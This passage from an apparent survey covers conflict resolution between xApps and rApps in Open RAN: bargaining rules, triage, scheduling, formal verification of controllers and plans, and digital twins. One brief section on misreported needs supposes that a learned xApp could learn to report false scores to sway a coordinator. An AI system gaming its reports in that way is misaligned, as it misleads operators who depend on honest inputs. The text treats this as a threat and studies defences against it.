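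Another formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, is designed to give each side the same fraction of the best result it could get. In a comparison of four bargaining rules for two intents that requested different antenna tilts, it was the fairest by Jain's index, which measures how equal the outcomes are. The index therefore suits an operator that wants equal treatment, but not one that puts emergency coverage first.

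QACM (QoS-Aware Conflict Mitigation), which Wadud and colleagues published in 2024, takes a service threshold and a weight for each xApp, plus a model that predicts how a setting would affect that xApp's KPI. It then searches for a value for the setting that meets as many xApps' thresholds as possible and keeps the weighted shortfalls small.

In the power example, suppose energy needs a score of at least 0.4 and coverage at least 0.5. Only medium power meets both thresholds. If coverage needs 0.7 instead, no setting meets both. Medium power falls 0.1 short on coverage, and high power falls 0.3 short on energy. A simplified version of QACM that minimises the weighted shortfall selects medium power unless coverage has more than three times the weight of energy.

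*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) reports that QACM outperformed the baseline methods both with and without priorities. The paper also notes that QACM's main weakness is its reliance on accurate KPI predictions, since radio conditions change constantly. QACM may therefore miss a threshold on the network that it met in the model.

### Trying actions in a simulated network

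COMIX tests each xApp's proposed action in a simulated copy of the network and applies the one that scores better, so its results depend on how closely the copy matches the real network. Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues (2025) tested COMIX with two learned xApps that set the transmit power of three radio units serving 12 users. One xApp maximises throughput and the other throughput per watt.

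They compared five ways to score an action:

- highest total throughput
- lowest power
- highest throughput per watt
- fewest users below 2 Mbps
- fewest users below 2 Mbps per watt

Without COMIX, the latest command took effect, which amounted to a random choice between the xApps. The network used less power under all five scoring rules than it did without COMIX. Only the throughput rule increased the total data rate, and Giannopoulos and colleagues note that it can do so by giving very high speeds to users near a radio unit while others get too little.

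COMIX chose the energy xApp's action most of the time, so an operator might get much of the same saving by always giving that xApp priority, without simulating the network. The study didn't test this. The simulator had also been used to train both xApps, so the test couldn't show what happens when the simulated network doesn't match the real one.

The last two scoring rules are meant to break ties in favour of the action that uses less power. They subtract 1/(1 + exp(−P)) from the score, where P is the total power in watts. This works for the paper's example of 2 and 3 watts, where the terms are 0.88 and 0.95. But at 50 and 100 watts, a computer using standard precision would round both terms to 1, leaving the tie in place. The three radio units can use up to 240 watts together, so the published formula could often fail to choose the lower-power action.

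COMIX also can't create a compromise, so if one xApp proposed low power and the other high, it would never evaluate medium power. A method by Almohammedi and colleagues, which the survey describes, tests 21 mixtures of the two requested values. If its predictions become too unreliable, it returns to the best action it has already evaluated.

### Scheduling and merging xApps

Some xApps work well separately but not together. Cinemre and colleagues trained one xApp to set transmit power and another to assign groups of PRBs to users. In a simulation with four radio units and 16 users, running both without coordination reduced performance by 5 percent with light traffic and slow users, and by 16 percent with heavy traffic and fast users. One cause was that the power xApp could assign power to PRBs that no user had, while the other xApp gave many PRBs to a user with little power.

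Cinemre and colleagues trained a scheduler to choose which xApps run, based on the users' average speed, the traffic load and the operator's target KPI. The scheduler doesn't retrain the xApps, so it is compatible with O-RAN rules that require vendors to train and validate xApps before deployment.

The first version could run either xApp or both. When it switched one off, that xApp's last setting stayed in place. This version did better than running both xApps without coordination, but worse than running one of them alone. The second version could also choose two simple applications that follow a fixed baseline allocation, one for power and one for PRBs. The second version achieved the highest total data rate of all the options.

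This is likely because the researchers trained each learned xApp with the other resource divided equally. Pairing a learned xApp with a simple one recreates those conditions, whereas a frozen setting becomes less suitable as users move. The scheduler's goal was to maximize the total data rate, so it could still leave a user at the edge of a cell with poor service. An operator that wanted a minimum speed for everyone would have to change the goal and retrain the scheduler.

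Distillation replaces several learned xApps with one. Engineers record how the original xApps act in many situations, then train a single neural network to reproduce their behavior. The new xApp issues one set of commands, which removes conflicts between commands from the original xApps. Cinemre and colleagues caution that the result depends on the quality of the original xApps and that training requires a large amount of data. Engineers may also have to repeat the process when conditions change.

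Distillation makes the operator's priorities harder to find. If the energy xApp chose low power where the coverage xApp chose high power, the training method has to favour one or blend the two. That choice is stored in the neural network's weights, where an operator can't read or change it as easily as a ranking.

### Relaxing targets under hard limits

xTRUCE, a method in the survey, separates hard limits from targets. The hard limits come from physics or from the operator, and the method never relaxes them. If the xApps' targets can't all be met within those limits, it relaxes the targets in order of priority.

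Suppose the operator sets a hard limit of 0.5 for the coverage score in the power example. This rules out low power, however much energy it would save. The energy xApp's target is 0.7 and the coverage xApp's is 0.8, and no setting meets both. If energy has the lower priority, its target is lowered first and the cell uses high power. If coverage has the lower priority, its target can be lowered only to the hard limit of 0.5. The energy target still can't be met, so it must be lowered too, and the cell uses medium power.

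xTRUCE was tested in simulation and with real radio signals on an open-source testbed. Its main advantage for operators is that the order of priorities is explicit, so they can check whether coverage ranks above energy without knowing how the software calculates its scores.

### Deciding whether to intervene

Resolving a conflict has its own costs. It uses computing time and signalling, delays commands, and can disturb other control loops. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, therefore compare the cost of intervening with the harm the conflict would cause. For each possible intervention, they calculate

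U = ηL − ξu − C

L is the expected harm if nothing is done, η is the share of that harm the intervention would remove, and C is the cost. The uncertainty u lowers the score, and ξ sets by how much.

The system intervenes if U is above 0.18 and uncertainty is low enough. It leaves the conflict alone if U is below −0.02, and otherwise waits and checks again. After two delays, it intervenes anyway. Suppose QACM would remove 88 percent of the harm with a penalty of 0.15, and that ξ = 0.05 and u = 0.4. An expected harm of 0.5 gives U = 0.27, so the system intervenes. A harm of 0.3 gives 0.094, so it waits. A harm of 0.15 gives −0.038, so it does not intervene.

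In 30 simulated runs with four xApps, the system waited in 67 percent of conflicts, intervened in 20 percent and left 13 percent alone. The table compares this system with two simpler policies.

| Policy | Interventions per run | Average U per intervention | Average U per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene whenever U is positive | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

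Triage had the largest gain per intervention but the smallest total gain. Nearly half of its interventions happened only because the waiting limit was reached. These scores come from the same formula that made the decisions, so they don't show whether users would have had better service. The formula also includes the operator's judgement of each KPI's importance, and Wadud and colleagues describe the thresholds as a statement of how much risk the operator accepts.

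A second study, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), tested triage in a closed loop, where each decision changes the simulated network before the next one. It used a coverage xApp that requests more transmit power when the signal is weak and an energy xApp that requests less. The operator requires a signal of at least −95 dBm. On this scale, −90 is stronger than −95.

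The system predicts the signal after both changes and allows for an error of 3.36 decibels (dB), which covered 95 percent of past predictions. Suppose one xApp requests an increase of 1 dB and the other a cut of 1 dB, so the predicted signal equals the current one:

| Current signal | Decision | Change sent to the base station |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | Leave the conflict alone | Both the increase and the cut |
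| −95 dBm | Wait | Only the increase |
| −102 dBm | Intervene | Only the increase |

At −90 dBm, the signal would meet the limit even with an error of 3.36 dB. If the system has already waited two cycles, it allows as much of the cut as the limit permits. At −92.5 dBm, that is about 14 percent of the requested cut.

The simulation had 13 base stations and 117 users. Averaged over 20 runs, the results were:

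| Policy | Throughput | Energy | Decisions made with signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.40 Mbps | 4,513 joules | 92.8% |
| Coverage always has priority | 76.80 Mbps | 4,426 joules | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 Mbps | 4,396 joules | 58.2% |

In one run, triage intervened in 280 of 400 conflicts, 30 percent fewer than the priority rule. But waiting also withholds the power cut. With those cases included, triage changed the outcome of 381 conflicts, only 4.75 percent fewer than the priority rule.

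Two results are hard to explain. The priority rule blocked every conflicting power cut, so it should have kept the signal at least as strong as triage did, but the signal was too weak more often. The policy that let every cut through nevertheless used the most energy. Wadud and colleagues attribute triage's improvement to how it handles each conflict, but this doesn't explain either result.

The system's statistical guarantee also covers less than the headline figures suggest, because it applies only to conflicts the system leaves alone. These made up only 4.8 percent of conflicts in the test. The guarantee limits how often the signal will be too weak in these cases, and in the test the signal was never too weak after the system left a conflict alone. Across the whole test, the signal was too weak at more than half of all decisions.

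### Conflicts between intents

Resolving a conflict over one parameter doesn't help if the operator's goals are incompatible. If one intent limits a phone to 2 Mbps and another guarantees the same phone 3 Mbps, no choice of xApps can satisfy both.

In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use language models to decide which new intents to accept and which xApps should carry them out. One agent proposes a combination of xApps, and ordinary software deploys it and checks the KPIs. If any intent misses its target, a second agent looks for the cause and the first agent tries again, up to ten attempts in total.

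The system is designed to accept as many new intents as possible while still meeting the targets of every existing one. This favours whoever asked first, so if a video service already uses the capacity that a hospital needs, the system rejects the hospital's intent. Each new intent also counts equally, so accepting two minor intents scores higher than accepting one vital intent. Li and colleagues leave priorities and negotiation over requirements to future work.

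The test used a simulated network with 17 xApps and ten cases, which contained 29 new intents, six of them deliberately impossible to meet. Using GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight language model, the system accepted 15.4 new intents on average, and all accepted and existing intents met their targets in 9 of the 10 cases. No earlier method accepted more than one new intent. The best any of them did at meeting all targets was 7 cases, and only by rejecting every new intent.

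The comparison favours the new system because the earlier methods had only one attempt and no feedback. The second agent's diagnosis helped the weaker model more, raising the number of accepted intents from 3.2 to 12.8 with Qwen 72B and from 14.2 to 15.4 with GPT-OSS.

If the system learned from failed attempts on a live network, any attempt could worsen service for existing customers. Each check in the simulation lasted two minutes, so ten attempts would take at least 20 minutes. Li and colleagues also ran a small live test with one cell and two commercial 5G modules. In one case, the system accepted a 2 Mbps limit for a device and rejected a 3 Mbps guarantee for the same device. Each goal was achievable alone, and an operator might have preferred the guarantee.

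Negotiation would let the parties change their requests. In MAESTRO, which the survey describes, language-model agents negotiate for businesses that share a network, and an arbiter run by the operator oversees them. In experiments that gave the agents different personalities, a vulnerable agent could be pushed into demanding extreme throughput. The outcome could therefore depend on both a customer's needs and how its agent responds to pressure.

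Equipment and software suppliers are also working on conflicts between their agents. In *Red Hat and Ericsson tackle conflict in multivendor autonomous networks*, Le Maistre (2026) interviewed Chris Thornton of the software company Red Hat and Jörg Niemöller of Ericsson about the TM Forum project Conflict Management in Intent-Based Networks Phase Two. Niemöller also worked on the Ericsson system that compares the penalties for missing different intents. Telecompaper's *Aira details Moonshot Catalyst project on agentic conflict management* names Aira Technologies as the technical lead and lists nine supporting operators, including Vodafone, T-Mobile and Telstra. Their support suggests that operators expect such conflicts in practice, but it isn't evidence that any particular rule resolves them well.

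### Scores on different scales

Adding scores makes sense only if a point has the same value in every xApp's scores. Suppose the coverage vendor in the power example scores settings from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Its scores double to 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8, and the sums become 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9. High power is now selected instead of low power, although the network has not changed.

The product avoids this problem, because doubling one xApp's scores doubles all three products and leaves their order the same. But the order does depend on where each scale starts. If the coverage vendor adds 0.5 to every score, the products become 0.70, 0.55 and 0.14, and low power ranks first instead of medium. The order of the sums would stay the same, since every sum rises by 0.5.

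Nash bargaining measures each controller's gain over its outcome without an agreement. In a network, someone has to choose that fallback, which could be the current power setting, a safe default or the result of letting the latest command override earlier ones. Each choice can lead to a different compromise.

The operator can avoid relying on vendors' scales by writing the scoring functions itself in real units, such as kilowatt-hours and users without service. It would then have to choose how to weight these quantities against each other, as a developer does when writing a reward function.

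### Misreported needs

A vendor can also distort its scores deliberately. If the coverage vendor reports 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9 instead of its true scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the products become 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, and the coordinator picks high power, the vendor's preferred option. The vendor gets this result by understating its scores for the other two options, including the compromise, while reporting its true score for high power.

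In a simulation of five cells, Banerjee and colleagues found that a function reporting false scores could reduce overall performance by 10 percent. If an xApp's reports affect its reward during training, it might learn to report false scores without its vendor intending it.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, from economics, makes honesty the best strategy. It picks the option with the highest total reported score and charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. With honest scores, it chooses low power, and the coverage xApp gets 0.2 and pays nothing. If the coverage xApp inflates its score for high power to 1.2, the mechanism chooses high power. The coverage xApp then gets its true value of 0.9 but must pay 0.9, because the energy xApp's score drops from 1.0 to 0.1. This leaves the coverage xApp with 0 instead of the 0.2 it would have got by reporting honestly.

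The survey found no study that applies this mechanism to conflicts in radio networks. Control applications generally cannot pay each other in money, and the value of a setting is hard to determine because KPIs are uncertain and each action affects the results of other actions.

Researchers have proposed other protections. Banerjee and colleagues add randomness to the coordinator's decisions, which makes them harder to manipulate. Armstrong and colleagues' TACIT lets rApps vote on each other's proposals and gives less weight to those whose past predictions were wrong. In a simulation with 19 cells and seven rApps, it reduced the influence of a failing rApp. Their related system, ORACLE, records each prediction and its outcome in a shared ledger that others can audit. ORACLE took 15.4 seconds per decision on average, which is too slow for xApps but possibly acceptable for rApps.

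These checks work best when a false report leads to a measurable error. They work less well when a vendor overstates how much its customers value coverage, because that claim isn't a prediction anyone can check.

### Oscillation after a settlement

Even under a fair rule, the coordinator can keep switching between settings. In the power example, medium power wins with a product of 0.30. If the coverage score for low power, and with it the product, moves between 0.28 and 0.32 as users come and go, the coordinator switches back and forth between low and medium. Each switch could trigger handovers and disturb neighbouring cells, while improving the combined score by only about 7 percent.

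AURA, a method for coordinating rApps, limits such changes with a deadband, which filters out differences too small to matter, and a dwell time, which is the minimum period a setting must stay in place. In this example, a deadband of 10 percent would stop the switching. AURA also enforces rules about which combinations of actions are feasible. In a test on open-source 5G software, the rApps settled on a stable result, but the test covered only a limited scenario with one kind of shared resource.

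Other methods make rejected applications wait. Kurtulan and colleagues' system predicts the effect of each combination of requests over the next five seconds, chooses the best combination and blocks the rejected requests for those five seconds. This stops an xApp from repeating its request immediately, but the conflict can return when the block ends.

Mathematical guarantees of stability are rare. Tall and colleagues derived one in 2014 for interacting functions in self-organising networks. Studies of learned controllers that adapt to each other report stable training in experiments, but none of the studies surveyed includes a general proof that the controllers will settle.

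A long dwell time can also keep a bad setting in place. If a neighbouring cell fails just after the coordinator has chosen low power, users may lose coverage until the dwell time ends. The operator could let a coverage alarm end the dwell time early, but an xApp that can raise that alarm could then use it to reopen any decision that went against it.

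## Checking controllers and plans with formal methods

Tests and simulations cover only the situations that someone tried. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds in every situation a model allows, or to find a situation where it fails. For a controller that puts cells to sleep, engineers can check the trained neural network that chooses its actions, a simplified model of its policy, or a plan that combines a sleep command with other commands. A proof about one of these doesn't apply to the others, because the network may not behave like the simplified model, and even good decisions can cause harm if the commands take effect in the wrong order.

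### Model checking a cell-sleep policy

In model checking, software takes a description of every state a system can be in and every step between states, and checks all the states and steps against a property. In probabilistic model checking, each step also has a probability or a rate, so the software can calculate how likely an event is or how much power the system uses on average.

*Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (Metere, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the model checker PRISM to study three cells and nine users at fixed locations. Each cell is either operating or on standby and can serve up to five users. Each user is either on or off and is connected to at most one cell. In the base version, users stay on for 100 time units on average and off for 10.

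A user who switches on joins a randomly chosen operating cell that covers them and has room. If there isn't one, the user wakes a cell on standby. If that is impossible too, the user gets no service. A cell goes on standby when it serves nobody.

The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which means that the next step depends only on the current state. If nothing else happens first, a step with rate λ occurs within t time units with probability

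1 − e^(−λt)

Each user switches off at a rate of 0.01 per time unit, so the chance that a particular user switches off within 10 time units is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent.

One property was the long-run average power. An operating cell uses 1 unit of power and a cell on standby uses 0.01. PRISM calculated an average of 2.27 units for the three cells, about 24 percent less than if all of them stayed on.

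Another property was service availability. For each user, PRISM calculated the chance of connecting within a given time, starting from the worst state in which the user is on but has no connection. Seven users had about a 97 percent chance of connecting within 4 time units. The other two had just under a 50 percent chance even within 20 time units. Only one cell covers these two users, and it can serve only five of the six users it covers.

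In this small network, raising each cell's capacity from five users to six nearly removed this problem for the affected user whose results the paper gives. It also saved power, because two cells could serve everyone while the third stayed on standby almost all the time. Lowering the capacity to four increased power use and made service worse.

### What the PRISM model left out

The model assumes that every covered user has a good enough signal and never moves. It also has no handovers, so a user keeps the same cell until switching off, and the policy can't empty a cell by moving its users elsewhere. Time and power have no real units, so "4 time units" could mean 4 seconds or 4 minutes. Metere and colleagues say that models this small aren't suitable as working xApps.

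The model also has no learned controller. Metere and colleagues assume an xApp could learn how often users switch on and off, but they enter those rates by hand. They conclude that AI predictions can improve decisions about when cells sleep, but all six versions they tested use the same switching policy, so the results don't show this. Lu and colleagues point out in their survey that the study verifies a model, not a controller's trained weights.

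Larger networks are hard to check because the number of states grows very quickly, a problem called state explosion. Each user can be on or off and connected to one of the three cells or none, which makes eight combinations. Each extra user multiplies the maximum by eight, so nine users could have up to 8⁹, or about 134 million, combinations, although limits on coverage and capacity rule out many. For larger networks, Metere and colleagues suggest sampling simulated runs, which is faster but gives estimates and doesn't suit long-run averages.

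### What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network verifier works on the trained network itself. Suppose a very small network decides whether a cell sleeps, using only the cell's load x, which ranges from 0 to 1. It first calculates

h = max(0, 10x − 2)

The controller then scores "stay on" as h and "sleep" as 1 − h, and picks the option with the higher score. An engineer wants to prove that the cell never sleeps when its load x is 40 percent or more. For x between 0.4 and 1, h lies between 2 and 8, so "stay on" scores at least 2 and "sleep" at most −1. This proves the property for every load in the range, including loads that nobody tested.

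If the load range starts at 0.2, h lies between 0 and 8, and the possible scores for the two actions overlap. The verifier then has to split the range into smaller parts or search it for a failure. At a load of 0.2, "sleep" scores 1 and "stay on" scores 0, so this input is a counterexample.

Real neural networks contain many units like h, each of which either outputs zero or follows a straight line. With 64 units, there are up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of these two cases, about 18 billion billion. Verifiers use bounds like those above to rule out large groups of combinations at once. If a verifier runs out of time, it reports "unknown", meaning it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

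Researchers first applied formal methods to learned controllers elsewhere in computer networking. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covered controllers for internet congestion, video streaming and job scheduling. *Canopy* (2024) used a verifier during training to measure how far a congestion controller was from provably meeting a property, so that training could reduce the gap.

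### A direct check of a slicing agent

In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) verified the neural networks of CMARS, the constrained slicing system for open RAN described earlier. This is close to verifying an xApp directly, but they checked the networks in isolation, not on a running RIC. Lu and colleagues describe direct verification of neural xApps as less developed than verification of simplified models. The PRISM study is the only formal verification work in their table of research on trustworthy RAN control.

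Earlier checks of network controllers mostly covered particular inputs that an expert had chosen, or small changes around them. Zangooei and colleagues' tool, diffRL, covers a whole region of inputs by comparing two copies of the same network. One copy receives an input x and the other receives a slightly different input x + s. For robustness, the tool tries to prove that

|π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d

for every x in the region and every s whose components are all between −ε and ε. Here π is the agent's policy and d is the largest acceptable change in its action.

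CMARS chooses how many resource units to give a slice. The researchers checked three properties:

- If other slices need more, this slice's allocation shouldn't rise sharply.
- If this slice's signal gets worse, its allocation shouldn't fall sharply.
- Small changes in any of the inputs shouldn't change the allocation sharply.

The tool lists every pair of allocations that would break a property, then uses a verifier to check whether any permitted inputs could produce each pair. For the version of CMARS with 30 allocation levels, this takes 105 checks for each of the first two properties and 210 for the third.

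The verifier found a failure in a lightly loaded cell with few devices and no recent SLA violations. CMARS gave the slice 3 units, but gave it 29 when the inputs changed by no more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measurement noise could cause a change that small, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that exact combination of inputs.

An agent can pass these checks and still perform poorly. The limit d for this version was 16 units, so an agent could pass even if measurement noise moved its allocation by 15 units, about half of the total. (The published formula also allows a change of 16, but the number of questions shows the tool counts 16 as a violation.) An agent that always gave the slice 3 units would pass all three checks, however badly it served users. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a constant action can satisfy such properties, and recommend applying them to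 agents that already perform well.

### Network size, input ranges and continuous actions

Slightly enlarging a neural network can make it much harder to verify. For versions of CMARS with two layers of 32 units, one of the three verifiers resolved every query within the 10-minute limit. When a third layer added about 1,000 parameters, that verifier timed out on some queries.

A larger neural network may not perform better than a smaller one. Zangooei and colleagues also checked two versions of Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming, one with about 103,000 parameters and the other with about 27,000. The two earned nearly the same reward during training, but for one property the smaller version had about 45 percent fewer unknown results. This gives developers who plan to verify a controller a reason to choose the smallest neural network that performs well enough.

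Verification results also depend on the range of inputs checked. Aurora, a congestion controller, has nine inputs. With each input limited to the middle 70 percent of its range, all three verifiers proved all three of Aurora's properties. However, those limits include only about 4 percent of the possible input combinations (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Over the full ranges, one verifier found violations of all three properties and the other two ran out of time. An operator who saw only the first result could easily overestimate how much it covered.

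The tool can check every forbidden pair of actions in CMARS because CMARS picks from a fixed list. A controller with continuous actions, such as one that can set transmit power to any value within a range, can't be checked pair by pair. Aurora's actions are continuous. Its network outputs the mean of a bell curve, and the agent draws each action at random from that curve. Zangooei and colleagues compared the means, so their proofs cover the agent's average choice but not each random draw. They also used a retrained version of Aurora because many verifiers can't handle the smooth functions in the original network.

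Further training can invalidate a proof about a controller. Some properties that held at one stage of Pensieve's training failed at a later one. An agent that keeps learning on a live network, such as xSlice, would need a new check after each update to its weights.

Most of these checks also cover only one decision at a time. In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) explain that each decision affects the conditions for the next, so the computation needed for verification can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They consider formal verifiers too slow for near-real-time use and propose a lighter check based on decision trees, which classify data through a series of simple questions.

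The verifier xApp uses a user's KPIs to predict which slice the user belongs to. A wrong prediction could mean that traffic has changed or that the slicing agent is treating the user unusually. The predictions were 82 percent accurate for an agent that favours broadband, so raising an alarm on every wrong prediction would flag 18 percent of that agent's test samples. They were 91 percent accurate for an agent that favours low delay. The verifier doesn't use the agent's proposed allocation as an input, so it can detect unusual conditions but can't prove that an action is safe.

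### Safe commands in an unsafe order

A plan that combines several commands can fail because of timing, even when each decision is sound. Suppose a plan moves a phone from cell A to cell B and then puts cell A to sleep. The handover command travels over E2 and the sleep command over O1. Both commands are valid, and the phone has service at the beginning and end of the plan. But if the sleep command takes effect first, the phone loses its connection.

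*VeraRAN* (Hou and Yang, 2026) presents a system that checks plans before any command is sent. The system models up to six events for each action: request, delivery, acceptance, application, completion and observation. Only application changes the network. A base station may accept a handover command before the phone has moved, so acceptance alone doesn't mean it is safe to continue.

Each event has a range of possible delays, measured in steps called ticks. Suppose the system sends both requests at tick 0. The handover takes effect after 1 to 4 ticks and the sleep command after 2 to 5, which gives 16 combinations. The handover comes first in ten and the sleep command in three. In the other three, both take effect in the same tick, and the verifier explores both orders. It explores all the other combinations too, and might report a run in which cell A sleeps at tick 2 and the phone moves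 at tick 4.

A component called VeraSync then adds a barrier, a rule that one action must wait for evidence that another has taken effect. Here, cell A can't sleep until there is evidence that the phone has moved to cell B. If the equipment can hold a command before applying it, the system sends the sleep request without waiting, and the equipment holds it until that evidence arrives. Otherwise, the system waits for the evidence before sending the request.

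VeraRAN then rechecks the whole plan, because a barrier can solve one problem and cause another. If the system waits for the handover to finish before sending the sleep request, the plan might not finish until tick 9, because the handover could take until tick 4 and the sleep command another 5 ticks. If the deadline were tick 8, VeraRAN would not certify the plan. A plan passes only if every possible run stays safe and finishes on time, so one that stays safe but can get stuck fails.

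The same method applies to moving spectrum between slices. Suppose two slices have quotas of 20 and 10 PRBs, the total must never fall below 30, and a plan moves 5 PRBs from the first to the second. If the cut takes effect first, the total falls to 25. A barrier makes the increase happen first, so the total rises to 35 and then returns to 30. This works only if the cell has 5 spare PRBs, so VeraRAN has to check the cell's capacity as a separate property. The plan would fail that check in a full cell.

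Waiting for a fixed time is simpler than waiting for evidence that the first action has taken effect, but less reliable. In Hou and Yang's simulations, a 60-millisecond wait prevented the unsafe order in 23 of 30 handover-and-sleep runs and 17 of 30 quota runs, while waiting for evidence prevented it in every run. In a separate test, a 120-millisecond wait was safe in all 30 runs with normal delays but in only 23 of 30 with longer delays. With normal delays, waiting for evidence was also 62 milliseconds faster at the median.

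### Results for plans written by language models

Hou and Yang asked two language models to write plans for 192 cases involving energy, mobility and slices. Half of the cases had urgent deadlines. Ordinary software first checked each plan's format, starting conditions and individual actions, but not the effects of delays. VeraRAN then checked the plans that passed.

| Model | Deadlines | Plans that passed local checks | Plans that could run unsafely |
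|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | Urgent | 81 | 50 |
| 35 billion parameters | Relaxed | 96 | 1 |
| 4 billion parameters | Both | 148 | 119 |

For the larger model, 51 of 177 plans, or 28.8 percent, could run unsafely. All 51 began and ended in a safe state, so checking only the final settings would have missed them. The overall rate depends heavily on the share of urgent plans. If only a tenth were urgent, the same failure rates would make about 7 percent of all plans unsafe. These figures count plans with at least one unsafe run and don't measure how often such a run would occur on a real network.

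Hou and Yang tested repairs on a separate set of 144 plans, each with 4 to 30 actions. Every plan had passed the local checks but had at least one unsafe run. After VeraSync added barriers, VeraRAN certified all 144. They had finalized the repair rules before selecting these plans, and they didn't select plans based on whether the repair worked.

The perfect result for the 144 plans doesn't show what share of an operator's real plans VeraRAN could repair, because the result applies only within a declared domain. That domain consists of descriptions of eight types of action, limits on their delays, and templates for the barriers VeraRAN can add. VeraRAN can't repair a plan that needs a different kind of change, such as an extra action. In another test, it certified all 100 changes that its rules could express and rejected all 290 that they couldn't.

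The barriers left about 87 percent of action pairs free to happen in any order. For at least 95 percent of the plans, the latest possible finish was tick 17 or earlier. Carrying out the actions one at a time would also prevent unsafe orders, but only half of the plans could then finish within the 64-tick limit. All of them could finish within a 128-tick limit, but the 95th percentile of the latest possible finish rose to 118 ticks.

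Ten actions can happen in more than 3.6 million orders, so checking every order can take a long time. VeraRAN saves time by separately checking groups of actions that can't affect each other. For plans with 40 actions, this reduced the number of states from 35,481 to 1,780, and 95 percent of checks finished within 327 milliseconds. When 100 actions were all linked, the median check took 27.9 seconds, which would be too slow for an xApp but could suit an rApp.

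### Wrong properties and inaccurate models

A proof can be correct even if the property it proves omits something the operator cares about. VeraRAN's rule for the sleeping cell requires every phone listed in the plan to move before the cell sleeps. If the plan listed no phones because the cell was empty, VeraRAN could certify the plan even if no other cell covered the area. As with a shield, someone has to add a coverage rule.

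A phone might also join the cell after VeraRAN has certified the plan. The system compares version numbers before each delayed step and requires a new check if any have changed. This protects the new phone only if its arrival changes a version number.

AI-written proofs are reducing the work needed for verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows this with proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, work that once took experts years. However, operators still have to choose the right properties and make sure their models match the network.

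In the PRISM model, each user switches on and off independently of the others. At the end of a football match, thousands of people may start using their phones at once, so a cell could fill up much faster than the model predicts. PRISM's calculation would still be correct for the model, but an operator couldn't rely on it in that situation.

VeraRAN's proofs depend on its delay limits. If a handover takes longer than the model allows, the barrier keeps the cell on until evidence arrives or the certificate expires. The phone stays connected, but the plan may not finish and the operator may not save the energy it expected.

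Verifying a trained neural network directly requires no simplified copy of the controller, but the proof still doesn't check whether the controller's inputs are accurate. For example, a proof that the controller never puts a cell to sleep while the user count is above zero doesn't cover users missing from the count, such as the disconnected users in the earlier reward example.

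## Testing actions in a digital twin

VeraRAN can prove that a phone will move to another cell before its current one goes to sleep, but the proof doesn't give the download speed the phone will get afterwards. That speed depends on the new cell's signal, how many users share it and how often the base station has to resend packets. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the network that software updates with live measurements, can estimate such results. *ONDT* (2026) places twins between offline analysis and live deployment, as a stage where engineers can run an application with realistic traffic before it controls real equipment.

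A digital twin can include much more detail than a model built for a proof, but each run covers only one sequence of events, so successful runs don't rule out a failure under a different sequence.

### How an inaccurate twin approves a harmful action

Suppose an energy xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep, and the operator requires at least 10 Mbps for the users who would move to a neighbouring cell. The twin predicts 12 Mbps, so the action passes. But if the twin omits a hill that weakens the neighbouring cell's signal, those users might get only 7 Mbps in the real network.

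In *On the Effects of Modeling on the Sim-to-Real Transfer Gap*, McManus, Cui and colleagues (2024) found this kind of error in a virtual copy of POWDER, an outdoor radio testbed at the University of Utah. They compared three standard formulas for signal loss with measurements between rooftop radios. One formula predicted better signal quality than the radios measured, possibly because it didn't fully account for the campus's steep changes in height. The most accurate formula needed new coefficients because its usual values for cities, suburbs and countryside didn't fit the site.

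A digital twin's prediction errors do more harm when the controller chooses among many actions. Suppose 21 power settings would all give 10 Mbps, and the twin's predictions are off by up to 2 Mbps in either direction. A controller that picks the setting with the highest prediction will probably pick one predicted to give nearly 12 Mbps, and get 10. This can happen even if the twin's predictions are right on average across the 21 settings.

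### Inferring the configuration from measurements

*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that follows a live network and screens each action an xApp proposes. Live measurements don't include every setting a simulator needs, so OpenTwin infers the missing ones. The researchers ran a simulator 300 times with known settings and trained a model to infer the settings from the measurements.

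Some settings are easier to estimate from their effects than others. The average error was 4.4 percent for packet size and 10.8 percent for bandwidth, but 147 percent for the size of the buffer where packets wait. Queues stayed far below the buffer's limit, so changing the limit had no visible effect.

OpenTwin then runs the simulator with the inferred configuration and variations on it, and keeps the one whose output best matches the live measurements. In tests, this reduced the mismatch from 18.9 to 10.3 percent. But only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved closer to their true values, because different configurations can produce the same measurements.

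A digital twin with the wrong configuration can match current throughput but mispredict the effect of an action. For example, a user might get 20 Mbps from a strong signal in a busy cell or from a weak signal in an empty one. A twin configured for the wrong case would mispredict what happens when more users are moved into that cell.

### Calibration and drift

OpenTwin next compares the twin's output with each new measurement and learns a correction. If the simulator's load figure is always 20 percent too high, for example, the correction scales it down. OpenTwin blends two filters, one suited to gradual changes and one that adapts faster to sudden changes, according to their recent accuracy. Across seven simulated network sizes, calibration reduced the median error from 14.4–34.9 percent to 2.7–6.5 percent. At five of those sizes, the remaining error was no larger than the difference between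 two runs of the same simulator with different random seeds.

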